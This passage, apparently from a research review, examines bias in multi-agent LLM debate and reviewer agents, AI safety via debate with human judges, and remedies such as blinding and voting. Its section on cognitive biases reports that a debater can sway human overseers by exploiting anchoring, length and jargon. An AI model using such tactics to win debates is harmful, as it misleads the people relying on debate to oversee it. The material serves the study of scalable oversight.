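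*Judging with Many Minds* has the same difficulty, but it comes closest to testing an opposing reviewer against a planted verdict. A judge scores two answers to the same question, a critic comments on the scores, and the judge may then revise them. In the main experiments, the instructions encouraged the critic to reach a different verdict. One test adds a false claim that most people prefer one of the answers. Comparing the judge's verdicts before and after the critic's comments shows whether such a critic makes the judge less sensitive to the claim.

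The other three tests reverse the order of the answers, make one answer longer, or ask the models to reason about the question first. A single judge gave the same verdict with and without the change in 69% to 88% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The researchers also tried a meta-judge, a model that reads the verdicts of several judges and either selects one or reaches its own. The table shows how the share of unchanged verdicts differed from that of a single judge, in percentage points.

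| Change to the prompt | After the critic's first comments | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers reversed | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| One answer made longer | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Models asked to reason first | −11.1 | −2.0 |

After the first exchange, judges changed their verdicts more often in all four tests. Two more rounds brought almost no improvement. The researchers conclude that debate amplifies bias and that a meta-judge is less prone to it.

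The critic evidently did not help counter the claim about what most people prefer. It had seen the same claim, so it may have been influenced too. Using a critic that had not seen the claim would be a fairer test of whether opposition can correct a planted verdict.

It is less certain that debate made the judges more biased. The measure counts every changed verdict, so a judge that turned against the supposedly popular answer would also count as influenced. Debate also involves more steps than a single judgement, and the randomness each step adds could by itself make two verdicts differ more often. That would also explain why the largest drop followed a request to reason first, which is not an obvious source of bias. Researchers could run the same unaltered prompt twice, count how many verdicts change, and subtract that number.

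The meta-judge's better results fit this explanation too, because combining several independent verdicts reduces randomness. The meta-judge was slightly less consistent than a single judge when it drew on two judges, and there was no reliable difference overall when it drew on four. It also made no reliable difference whether the meta-judge reached its own verdict or selected one of the judges' verdicts.

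The choice of critic mattered more. The researchers modified how one critic processes text so that the order of the answers could not affect its verdict. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 79% of the time when it judged alone and 65% after three rounds with a copy of itself as critic. With the modified critic, the figure was 83%. Llama-3.3-70B with the modified critic was about as consistent as without debate on one set of questions and slightly less consistent on the other. The modified critic prevented most of the loss of consistency from debate, but it didn't reliably make the judge more consistent than it was alone.

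### Deferring to a peer

Conformity would be reasonable if the other agents knew more, but copies of the same model are equally likely to be right. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used this fact to measure unwarranted deference. Each of five identical agents saw its own previous answer and one peer's answer, labelled to show which was which. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded whether the agent adopted its peer's answer, kept its own or gave a third.

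Across many such disagreements, an agent that judged only the content should choose its own answer and its peer's about equally often. The researchers repeated the experiment without the labels, so that an agent could not easily tell which answer was its own. These are the results for questions from professional medicine:

| Model | Labelled: adopted peer's answer | Labelled: kept own answer | Anonymous: adopted peer's answer | Anonymous: kept own answer |
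|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 19% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 27% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 38% | 51% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 49% | 41% | 48% |

When the answers were labelled as its own and its peer's, Qwen2.5-32B gave up its own four times out of five, although its peer was no more likely to be right. It chose almost evenly between them when there were no labels. The answers were the same kind in both conditions, so the labels must have caused most of the deference.

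Across five models and four sets of questions, labels made agents favour their peers in 18 of 20 cases. Mistral was the exception in the other two. On school mathematics problems, it kept its own answer 54% of the time and adopted its peer's 23% of the time. Removing the labels changed these figures to 46% and 30%, which reduced its preference for its own answers but did not eliminate it. Anonymity brought most models closer to an even choice, but for Llama on the medical questions, it turned a preference for the peer's answer into an equally large preference for its own.

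These agents seem to behave differently from the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, which were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of a conversation. But those models rated an answer in isolation, while the agents here saw a rival answer and were invited to reconsider. A model may overrate its own answer until somebody disagrees and then give in too easily.

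Choosing evenly between two answers is not enough if agents ignore the arguments, so Choi and colleagues also looked at disagreements in which one of the two agents was right. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing the labels reduced the rate of harmful revisions by 64% and that of helpful ones by 15%, which made the ratio of helpful to harmful revisions about 2.4 times as high.

When two agents are identical, the first is right and the second wrong as often as the reverse. Revision therefore improves the average answer whenever agents correct a wrong answer more often than they abandon a right one. This standard is much easier to meet than the one for a reviewer of a system that is usually right, because these agents reconsider only when they disagree. In other models too, harmful revisions generally fell by a larger proportion than helpful ones. But some helpful revisions were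 also lost, which shows that deference had occasionally led an agent to the right answer.

### When people decide between AI arguments

The idea of using debate to help human judges comes from *AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person picks the winner. The aim is to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and the method depends on this making the truth easier to defend than a falsehood.

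Two experiments with reading comprehension questions provide some of the strongest evidence that debate can move judges towards the right answer. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judges could see only the passages the debaters quoted. In one, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for a wrong answer half the time.

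Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without any help. The figures for weaker language models acting as judges were 76% and 48%. Some of this gain comes from what the judges learned about the story, which any honest summary could have told them. The comparison with a single expert is better evidence for debate itself, because that expert also quotes the text.

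*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested judges who had already formed an opinion, which neither experiment described above did. The judges held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgements than a single AI adviser did, including among sceptics who had started out wrong. People with mainstream views gained more, so debate can make both groups more accurate without reducing the difference between them.

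### When one side exploits human biases

A debater can also try to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on people. Each of 369 participants read one AI debate about a detective story, but not the story itself, and chose which of two suspects was guilty. Those who chose correctly earned a small bonus.

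In most of the debates, one side presented its case in a way meant to exploit one of four biases: anchoring, a preference for longer arguments, a preference for technical language, or a tendency to overlook bad logic. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the presentation from the effect of being right.

The biased presentation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference of about 17 points between two versions of a debate, one in which the first side used the biased presentation and one in which the second side did. If people would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would choose a side that used it, and about 41% would choose that side if its opponent used it instead.

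For anchoring alone, the estimate was 9.2 points, but the interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the result could be due to chance. The other three estimates, each based on a fraction of the participants, were between 7 and 11 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The study therefore provides good evidence that biased presentation influences human judges, but only weak evidence that anchoring does so in a debate.

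Liu and colleagues had also selected the debates for their influence on language models. They used six models as trial judges and kept a biased debate only if it moved at least one of them towards the biased side and none away from it. Ordinary debates might therefore influence people less. But a developer or an AI system could select arguments in the same way to win a debate, so the result is relevant to deliberate manipulation.

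Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This 22-point difference looks like anchoring on the first account, and it is somewhat larger than the 17-point difference for biased presentation overall. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Researchers would have to reverse the order within each story to separate the two explanations.

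People who correctly identified the biased side were less likely to choose it (48%) than other participants (63%). Noticing the bias may have protected them, but they answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased. Only 30% correctly identified the biased side, so a system that relies on judges to notice manipulation would often fail.

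The study had no condition without a debate, so it cannot show whether the opposing side reduced the effect of biased presentation. But giving an opponent the chance to reply did not eliminate the effect.

### When the AI is usually right

In the debates so far, judges had no reason to favour either side at the start, but a person who checks an AI system's decisions usually knows that most of them are right. In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Recchia and colleagues told evaluators that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and tested simple ways of helping them check its answers.

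None of the methods had an overall advantage. In the first study, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not improve the overall result. In the second, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Like reviewer agents, debate can't easily improve accuracy when most answers are already right, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers that could be changed to wrong ones. Arguments for both sides may help people find errors, but they may also give people reasons to doubt correct answers.

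The growing confidence in wrong answers resembles confirmation bias, since people may have searched for support or read what they found too favourably. It could also be partly reasonable, because someone who knows that a model is usually right should interpret unclear evidence in its favour, and a plausible wrong answer may have real support online. The null result is limited to the simple methods tested, so it does not show that a longer debate, in which each side answers the other, would fail.

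Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier data that had seemed more encouraging. They concluded that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. As models learn more, that advantage will shrink, and a method that relied on it may stop working.

### Why the results differ

In the experiments with reading comprehension questions, the story usually settled the question, and the debater with the right answer could quote the relevant passage. A judge who saw that passage did not have to decide which debater was more trustworthy. In the detective debates, both sides worked from the same facts and disagreed about what they meant, so the way each side presented its case could influence the verdict more.

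The participants' explanations fit this account. Those who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. Participants chose what to focus on, so the difference may reflect the story they read or their own skill. But the difference is consistent with the results for logic problems that a short proof can settle.

Agents in multi-agent debates also see each other's reasoning, which on arithmetic problems can amount to a proof. Yet debate reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy more on arithmetic than on any other subject. Access to a proof is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to check it instead of giving way as soon as it sees a different answer.

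## Withholding the anchor and other remedies without an opposing agent

A reviewer agent is worth adding only if it improves decisions more than simpler remedies that don't require an opposing agent. One such remedy is blinding, which means withholding earlier verdicts or irrelevant context from whoever makes a judgement. Another is combining several independent answers.

### Seeing the evidence first

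Forensic scientists have developed procedures for blinding examiners because context can influence even experts. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. An examiner can do without some information, such as whether the suspect confessed, but needs other information that can also mislead her. For example, she has to see the suspect's fingerprint to make a comparison, but if she sees it first, she may work backwards from it and find features in a smudged crime-scene mark that aren't there.

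In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner analyses the evidence and records her judgement before she sees the suspect's sample and other context. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because an official inquiry had found that circular reasoning contributed to the Madrid fingerprint error. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version, in which experts start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before she sees anything the suspect wrote.

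*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police system that hides names and shows the reference print only after the examiner has analysed the mark. The system still shows a computer's similarity score, which can bias the comparison. The police are considering removing the score and shuffling the list of candidates, but this needs more research.

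### Blinding a model

A person can't forget a verdict she has read, but a developer can start a new session in which the model never sees it. For an agent that checks diagnoses, sequential unmasking could work like this:

1. A program removes the earlier diagnosis from the patient's file, along with any text that reveals it.
2. A model judges the remaining evidence in a fresh context.
3. The program saves this judgement, including its probability, so that no later step can change it.
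4. The model then receives the earlier diagnosis, with its source and known reliability, and gives a second judgement.
5. Whoever makes the final decision sees both judgements.

Telling a model to disregard information doesn't replace giving it a fresh context, because the information can still influence it. One prompt in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) tells the reviewer to commit to its own answer before it uses a proposed solution. The solution is already in the prompt, so it can influence that answer.

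Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested how well models can act as if they didn't know something. From an existing dataset, they prepared 65 scenarios in which someone must decide whether to approve a person's loan, promotion or similar request. Each scenario had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and a blinded version that mentioned neither. They measured the log odds of the model answering "yes" rather than "no", and how far these were from the log odds for the blinded version.

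| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B: distance from blinded answer | GPT-4.1: distance from blinded answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted copy, with the original still in context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 is enough to move a probability from 50% to 79%. Every instruction made the answers less like the blinded ones.

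The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, and with the redacted copy those differences were no longer detectable. But the instructions also moved the answers further from the blinded ones, largely by changing how readily the models answered "yes". Similarly, a hospital that told its model to ignore an earlier diagnosis might remove the diagnosis's influence but get different decisions than it would from the evidence alone.

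A fresh context avoids this problem if the redaction is complete. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. But Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of its questions, and GPT-4.1 in 33%. A diagnosis could leak in the same way, for instance if the file still listed a migraine drug. When the researchers supplied properly blinded answers, the models mostly followed them but sometimes overrode them in the user's favour. This is a good reason to save the blinded judgement separately.

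Withholding information has also helped with earlier verdicts, which, unlike race and gender, are anchors. In the messaging experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 corrected about twice as many errors when it could not see the wrong label.

A weak reviewer remains weak in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for errors planted in synthetic documents. A second review worked better in a fresh session than in the session that had produced the document, but the fresh review did not reliably outperform a single ordinary review across repeated runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analysed the data and found an F1 score of 28.6% for fresh reviews and 27.1% for reviews in the original context, a difference that could be due to chance.

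### When the withheld information matters

Blinding can discard useful evidence. In the migraine example, a reviewer that never sees the referral note puts the probability of migraine at 17%, although the note and the examination together support 44%. With a two-stage record, the reviewer first writes down odds of 1:5 from the examination alone. It then receives the note, which is right four times in five, and multiplies the odds by four:

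1/5 × 4/1 = 4/5

This gives the correct 44%. The record also shows how much weight the reviewer gave the note, which the final answer alone would not. If the reviewer had instead ended at 75%, or odds of 3:1, it would have multiplied its odds by 15 because of the note, when the note's reliability justified a factor of only four.

Disclosure helps only if the model can weigh the new information against what it already has. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that checked whether documents were up to date, using both the texts and a separate record. When the record had gaps, the judges missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. Warning them that the record was incomplete, or giving it less authority, restored most or all of these catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but false alarms also rose to about the same level as without the record. The judges seem to have switched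 from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing the two case by case. A model might likewise adopt or ignore an earlier diagnosis instead of weighing it.

### Combining independent answers

If several people or models judge the same evidence separately, combining their judgments may partly cancel out their errors. An average or median can combine numerical judgments, and a majority vote can combine categorical ones.

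Taking the average or median of several answers doesn't correct an error that they all share. Suppose the true value is 50 and an anchor draws three estimates up to 58, 60 and 62. Their average and median are both 60, which is still 10 too high. Averaging removes only the scatter of −2, 0 and +2 around 60.

More estimates don't help with the shared part. If the shift is 10 and independent errors scatter around it with a standard deviation of 6, the typical error of an average of *n* estimates is

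√(10² + 6²/*n*)

With the anchor, the typical error is 11.7 for one estimate and 10.2 for the average of nine. Without the anchor, averaging nine estimates would have cut it from 6 to 2. If a low anchor pulled estimates down to 40 just as strongly, the bias effect would be 20 however many estimates one averaged. With a majority vote, the effect can grow, as in the earlier example with five agents.

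Averaging can reduce anchoring if the estimators saw different anchors that pull in opposite directions, or if some saw none. It is therefore better to withhold the anchor from the estimators before combining their answers.

### Asking one model for several estimates

Asking for several estimates in a single reply takes less compute. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (An-Sheng Jhang, November 2026) compared this with asking for one direct answer. In the main experiments, the model gave five estimates and assigned each a likelihood weight, and Jhang took the weighted average. The five are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context, and the same anchor can influence them all.

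The anchoring test used numbers 1.5 times too high or too low, described in the prompt as coming from a random generator. With five estimates, the average anchoring index fell from about 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed little anchoring when they answered directly, so there was little to correct.

Results for other biases were also mixed. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and asked what they would have predicted. People usually overestimate how predictable the outcome was, but four model configurations leaned slightly the other way. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting, asking for five estimates changed the average shift from −4.0 percentage points to +0.5. When models were told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's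 error by 10.7 points and reduced Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. The method had no confirmed effect on the tendency to rate a combination of events as more likely than one of them, or on the preference for a default option. Three configurations also responded less to an adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances, so the method can weaken useful influences.

In a follow-up, Jhang tested four models, including Qwen3-8B, on problems with known answers. Some required updating a probability, and others described the same facts in terms of either success or failure.

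| How the model answered | Average error, updating problems (points) | Average error, success or failure problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic step by step | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Working through the arithmetic did best on both kinds of problem. Most of the harm from weights came from asking for them, since replacing them with equal weights on the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. One model accounted for most of the large improvement over direct answers on the success-or-failure problems.

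Changing the response scale also had mixed effects. In a pilot with four problems per condition, after conversion to percentages, GPT-4o-mini's answers after high and low anchors differed by 3.3 points on a scale of 100 and 0.9 on a scale of 13. This fits the idea that anchors affect how a response scale is used. But in a larger test of probability updating, the smaller scale increased the average error by at least 6.8 points.

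### Debate and voting at equal cost

A debate among five agents over three rounds takes 15 model calls, and each agent also has to read the others' messages. Comparing debate with a single answer therefore credits debate with any gain from the extra computation. A fairer comparison is with a vote among independent answers that uses about as much computation. The studies below made this comparison on ordinary questions without a planted anchor, so they measure accuracy and computation but not whether debate reduces bias.

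In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine sets of problems, using about six model calls per debate. The table averages GPT-4o-mini's results over the seven sets where voting was possible.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 74.0% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 79.0% |
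| Vote among several step-by-step answers | 80.4% |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 77.7% |
| Affirmative agent, opposing "devil" and judge | 71.3% |
| Best of the other three debate methods | 78.2% |

The method with an assigned opponent did worst, even worse than a single direct answer. Across all 36 combinations of model and problem set, it never did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer. It corrected many wrong answers but also changed many right answers to wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues allowed more computation, voting made better use of it than debate did.

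Later studies mostly agree. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate among small models beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three tasks, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the votes, mostly because agents had to reread each other's messages. Debate had a slight average advantage in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), where many gains and losses cancelled out. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate and voting were within one percentage point of each other at each of six budgets. For small models acting as judges, *SLMJury* (2026) reports 87.0% accuracy for the best debate and 89.6% for both the best single judge and the best vote among three.

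Agents may also do better if they revise their answers alone instead of debating them. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three models answered difficult general-knowledge questions. After three rounds of isolated self-correction, Qwen was right 66.7% of the time, Ministral 65.3% and Llama 47.7%. After three rounds of debate, the figures were 60.7%, 62.0% and 45.0%, and the debates used more than twice as many tokens.

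Whether one longer chain of thought can replace several agents seems to depend on the model and the task. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens, and the single agents did at least as well unless something impaired their use of the context. But in *Think More or Read More?*, debate beat one long chain of thought by up to 9.9 points with the small model Falcon3-7B. Voting gave the same advantage without any messages between agents, so the benefit came from making several attempts.

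Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of these it did no better than repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion may not be typical. Many of the original gains were also small enough to be due to chance. In the paper's own test, with Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions, debate was right 56.7% of the time and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 answers was right 58.1% of the time and used about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

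The debates ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, while five independent answers all agreed on a wrong answer for 2.4%. A person can use disagreement as a sign that a decision needs checking, and debate removed that sign from many wrong answers.

### Where communication helps

Debate may work better when the agents are different models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Zhang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B in Du and colleagues' form of debate. The mixed debates averaged 76.7% accuracy across all nine sets of problems, compared with 74.3% for debates using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for debates using only Llama-3.1-70B.

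The mixed debate also beat the average of the two models' single step-by-step answers, which was 72.5%. But GPT-4o-mini's step-by-step answers averaged 77.0%, so a developer who already had the stronger model would have gained nothing overall from the debate. The debate did improve on GPT-4o-mini's step-by-step answers for some problems, including a set of questions from school and professional exams, where it scored 70.1% compared with 66.4%. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison did not include a vote among independent answers from both models, which might have produced the same gain.

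Agents can also have useful information to exchange when each holds different evidence, as in the human experiments with divided information about job candidates. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama-3.1-8B the same four criteria favouring the wrong candidate, and divided six criteria favouring the right candidate among the copies. A vote among five answers chose the right candidate 7.7% of the time, and a vote among 30 did so only 1.0% of the time, because most copies made the same mistake. Debate used about as much compute as the larger vote and chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time.

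That is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates. Debate with messages from unrelated problems reached 24.8%, so the gain over voting may not have come from the agents' arguments. A single copy that saw all ten criteria was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth as many as the debate.
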